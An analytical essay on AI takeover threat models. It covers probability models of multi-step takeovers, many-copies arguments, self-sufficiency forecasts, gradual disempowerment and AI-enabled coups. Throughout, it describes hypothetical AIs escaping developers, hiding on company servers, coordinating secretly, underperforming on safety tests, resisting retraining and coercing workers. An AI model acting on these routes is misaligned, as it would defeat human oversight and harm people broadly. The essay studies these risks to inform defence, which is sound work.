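A large country's government already employs people with nearly every skill a takeover might use: hackers, virologists, spies, speechwriters, staff planners and supply officers. It also has an army, which an escaped AI would lack. No government has taken over the world, largely because other governments employ the same kinds of people and would resist. So for humans, at least, having the separate skills isn't enough. People who think it would be enough for AI usually point to something governments lack, such as an enormous number of copies all working toward the same goal.

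### Seven steps or seven routes

Suppose a takeover has seven steps. The AI escapes its developer, finds computers to run on, earns money, recruits people, stays hidden while it grows, gets control of weapons or essential services, and holds on to them when people fight back. If every step has to succeed, the chance of a takeover is the product of the separate chances:

chance = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

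Even an AI that is very good at everything, with a 90% chance of success at each of the seven steps, would complete all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

Now suppose that there are several ways to take over and any one of them is enough. If each of n routes has a chance q of working, then:

chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An AI that is unlikely to succeed by any single route to takeover could still be more likely than not to succeed by at least one. If each route independently has a 10% chance of working, trying three gives a 27% chance that at least one works, and trying seven gives a 52% chance.

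Both calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which they probably aren't. One ability, such as planning, may help with every step. In the extreme case, an AI that can manage one step can manage all seven, and its overall chance of success is 90%. Similarly, a single defense may block every route. If all seven routes start with an escape, having several doesn't help an AI that can't get past the developer's security.

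The chance of success also depends on whether people notice failures. In the seven-step calculation, any failure is final. An AI that could fail unnoticed and retry each failed step once would succeed 93% of the time. In the last row of the table, half of all failures lead people to shut the AI down.

| Assumption | Seven steps, 90% each | Seven routes, 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 48% | 52% |
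| Perfectly linked outcomes | 90% | 10% |
| Half of failures end the attempt | 67%, with one retry per step | 18%, trying one route after another |

In that last case, even unlimited routes would give only about 18%, because the AI would usually be caught before trying many of them.

A real attempt would probably combine the two models, with a few steps that every route needs and then a choice of routes. If the AI had a 50% chance of escaping and staying hidden, and then seven independent routes that each had a 10% chance of success, its overall chance would be about 26%. More routes couldn't raise that chance above 50%. Defenders therefore gain most from making the shared steps harder.

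All these inputs are invented, and researchers mostly disagree about them. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, grouped the argument into three premises, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. He suspected even this was too low because of what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. People dislike giving estimates close to 100%, so splitting an event into more steps tends to make it look less likely. They also forget to update later estimates on the success of earlier steps. An AI that has got through five hard steps is probably more capable than anyone thought, so its chance of getting through the sixth should go up.

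However, a takeover isn't necessarily unlikely because it requires many steps, or likely because there are many routes to it. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that ten steps with a 99% chance each still have about a 90% chance of all succeeding. The tests of individual jobs can't establish the probability of each step either, since nearly all of them measured success with an employer's help.

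### Human-level skill in very many copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could win without being smarter than people. His 2022 essay, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do by working remotely. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished training one can run a great many copies on the same chips. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second:

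10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years of work

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and they could find ways to run more copies on each chip.

A newer estimate has fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects that by about 2027 a developer could run millions of copies of a powerful model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at those speeds would do as much work as 10 to 100 million people, at least on tasks that don't have to wait for physical processes.

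Karnofsky thinks the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", meaning property where humans could not switch off the servers. Human allies might rent the buildings and computers in their own names. Or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and make it look as if they were doing ordinary work. If they already operated military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory or offer a government their help in return for protection. Most of these plans fail if people find out early what the AIs are doing.

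A second objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower all the others. Karnofsky answers that this doesn't help if the AIs cooperate with each other against humans. But he assumes that cooperation, asking readers to suppose that AIs try to overthrow humanity together and then arguing that they would succeed. If some of the AIs sided with humans, comparing the number of AIs with the number of people would no longer predict the winner.

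Running more copies of an AI also helps more with some skills than with others. A million copies can search a million programs for flaws or follow every official whose decisions matter. But if nobody will meet with an AI lobbyist, running more copies won't change that, and extra copies don't supply laboratory benches, trucks or legal standing.

No employer pays for secret cooperation, so it isn't on any list of job skills, and an AI could replace every worker in the economy without showing whether it could do it. Copies would have to recognize one another, agree on a plan and leave no trace that their developer could read. Karnofsky mentions that they could email each other, which would spread a plan but not hide it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that hundreds of copies can organize themselves without being told to, though OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of their activity weeks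 before. Doing every job also wouldn't show whether an AI could do badly on a safety test on purpose, keep a goal through retraining meant to remove it, or judge when an open takeover attempt would succeed.

### Whether the dangerous skills come first

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argues that we might never get the years of warning that some people expect from AI transforming the economy before it becomes able to take over. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could happen well before an AI controls anything. To bring this about, an AI with a flawed safety system might only have to persuade governments that the system works, and many respected people would probably be saying so already.

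His main argument is that economic growth is an unreliable warning sign whether the important skills arrive together or separately. If they arrive together, AI will go quickly from doing little of importance to doing everything, and growth figures will lag behind. If they arrive separately, the skills that give power could come before or after the ones that raise output.

Kokotajlo also gives reasons why power might come before faster economic growth. New abilities tend to appear in expensive systems, but to speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to build factories and win customers. An AI that secretly directs a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day to whoever was paying for it. He cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world growth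 didn't pick up much until around 1850. They did this while fighting one another, which he takes as a warning against relying on rivalry among AIs. But the Europeans had ships and soldiers, and their diseases killed much of the population of the Americas. Kokotajlo himself advises against leaning heavily on such analogies.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so useful AI should raise growth first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and by then AI might already be able to do the particular tasks that lead to a point of no return. The labor statistics are consistent with this, since the seven job families in the toolkit account for only about 3.2% of US pay, but they don't show that it will happen. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could instead come years after growth speeds up.

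Six years later, the skills have not arrived together. In late 2026, models could break into a hardened network without help, out-argue champion debaters and match professional forecasters, but they couldn't load a dishwasher and were mediocre shopkeepers. That fits Kokotajlo's second branch. The skills that arrived early help an AI gain access and influence people, but keeping machines running requires the lagging ones, so an AI that acted soon would have to rely on people for physical work.

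Kokotajlo described an unaligned AI's opponents as a small group who write blog posts, an assumption that has held up less well. By November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* was telling readers about a protest at Anthropic that day and jobs on congressional staffs. The same newsletter says that AI able to do all remote work, or to overthrow governments, may or may not arrive within a year.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a more detailed account of the order in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She measures automation in an industry by what would happen if all the humans left. AI reaches "adequacy" when the machines could still produce something, "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the humans. By this measure farming is still at zero, despite its tractors and harvesters, because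 they need people to start them.

A measure of the share of tasks AI can do could score a farm at 99% even if the crops died because AI couldn't repair the irrigation pump. A takeover that had to survive without human help could likewise fail because AI lacked one essential skill.

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research before it does in producing chips, power and robots. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would need far less data to learn a new skill, so the physical skills could follow quickly. If she is right, the order in which skills have arrived so far will be a poor guide to how long the last ones will take.

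### Surviving without people

Cotra's preferred milestone is a self-sufficient AI population. In January 2026 she defined it in Planned Obsolescence as a set of AIs, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

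Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is much too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. His median is 50 years. He once visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company behind the robots was much bigger, but they still weren't everywhere, even though they hadn't needed any major hardware breakthrough.

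Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, so better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't economical, whereas a human body can work for decades and repairs many of its own injuries. The robot arms needed only better software to stand bottles up reliably, which supports Cotra, but that experiment was too short to test Lee's point about wear.

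They also disagree about know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

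Their views are closer on an intermediate stage, in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He expects it would take tens of millions of people. For example, if a mine in Chile supplies something the AI needs, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the job that machines can't.

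An AI would need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone and survive, but not to take over. Cotra concedes that AI might keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for physical work. Dictators also depend on millions of farmers and electricians, who seldom stop work together because anyone who stops alone is punished and achieves nothing. An AI that read everyone's messages could make organizing a strike even harder.

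The number of people needed to keep AI running may therefore be more informative than the date when AI needs none. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could try to bribe or threaten enough of them, and a case officer's recruiting skills would matter more than robots. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. This number would measure one part of takeover risk more directly than any task share.

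### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is a transformative technology and will keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody changes how they work. They think institutions provide stability but need reform, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defense.

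*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind innovation. Hospitals learned to be careful from failures like the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

This argument is convincing about lawful adoption, but less so about an AI that breaks the law, which wouldn't wait for its methods to be approved. Slow adoption would still limit what such an AI could seize, since an intruder can do less with a hospital, power station or army that hasn't connected AI to its controls. But armed forces sometimes adopt AI quickly, as the rapid spread of the Maven targeting system shows.

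Kapoor and colleagues' research bears more directly on the combination premise. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected leading AI agents' papers, which is also evidence against Cotra's expectation that AI will soon do such research alone. Hacking is mostly checkable, because a command either runs or fails. Combining seven skills over many months, against people who respond, is about as open-ended as a task can be, and the AI couldn't practice the whole thing beforehand. AI could therefore excel at the separate skills for some time before it could combine them. It is unclear how long, since the same developers are trying hard to make AI better at long, open-ended work.

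### Losing influence through lawful work

An AI may not need to combine its skills secretly if people hand it the jobs. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which companies, governments and cultural institutions replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better. This can happen without any AI rebelling or any single system becoming dramatically more capable. These institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As that need disappears, people lose much of their ability to influence the institutions. For example, dockworkers can't put pressure on a port by striking if it can load and unload ships without them.

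On this route, the AI gains power from the jobs themselves. It works with permission the whole time, so it doesn't matter whether its skills would hold up if people resisted. The task share also becomes much more relevant, because lost wages are a rough measure of how much leverage people have lost. An AI that had taken over accounting, trucking and call centers would matter here, although none of those jobs looks dangerous.

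The change could start while people still hold the jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI models, expects humans to compete at first with teams of humans and AI rather than with AI alone. If these teams win business because they are more efficient, but their output reflects their human members' values less well, important work will drift away from what people want.

However, even if AI does a large share of job tasks, people haven't necessarily been disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for a permanent loss of power: people no longer have effective influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI doesn't automatically meet either condition. A country could automate its whole tax office and still vote to change the tax law. But if the officials who know how to run the office without AI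 have all retired, the country might struggle to put that change into effect.

Rob Wiblin, in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, suggests that if humans own all the AIs, they will also receive the income, so they won't be poorer. Duvenaud replies that competition can still push everyone toward a bad result, even if each person's AI is loyal to its owner. Ownership also depends on enforcement by courts and police, which would be among the institutions that no longer needed most people.

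*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to an AI with good values might lead to better decisions, and that people could deal with problems as they appear. It guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress, which a war, a financial crash or a political backlash could stop.

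The reply that people will respond in time is persuasive for the early stages, because people who lose their jobs can still vote and are likely to do so. It is weaker for the later stages, when governments might get most of their revenue from AI companies and most of their advice from AI. Tests of AI skills can't show whether people will act early enough, because that depends on politics.

### Coups with fewer people to refuse

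Seizing a government usually takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers, police and civil servants. A head of state, a general or the leaders of an AI company could then seize power with fewer people's cooperation.

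"AI-Enabled Coups" discusses the risks of AI that obeys one leader instead of the law, AI with secretly trained loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. Such a group could combine the skills much more easily than an escaped AI could, because its position, rather than any skill, already gives it money, legal standing and people who follow its orders. It could use AI only for the jobs where it expects people to object.

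Having fewer people involved can matter a lot even before AI replaces all of them. If each person in a targeting cell has a 0.1% chance of refusing an illegal order or exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is 86% in a cell of 2,000 but 2% in a cell of 20, the number who did the same work with Maven. This assumes people decide independently. In practice, soldiers are more willing to refuse once others have, which makes large groups even safer.

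AI could also be trained to refuse illegal orders, and a model that did so reliably might be a better safeguard than frightened conscripts. But copies of one model would tend to all refuse or all obey. Whoever controls the training could also train the model to stop refusing, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. Requiring several independent groups to approve any change to a military model would make this harder.

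A coup of this kind leaves humans in charge, so it isn't a takeover in the sense used so far, but it could turn into one. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, so a misaligned AI could easily keep the power for itself. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand over the power as instructed, that would at least be a sign that alignment was working.

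Measures of AI's share of job tasks leave out soldiers, so they would give little warning of a takeover. It would be better to track how many people must agree before a government can use force, which armed forces could count themselves.
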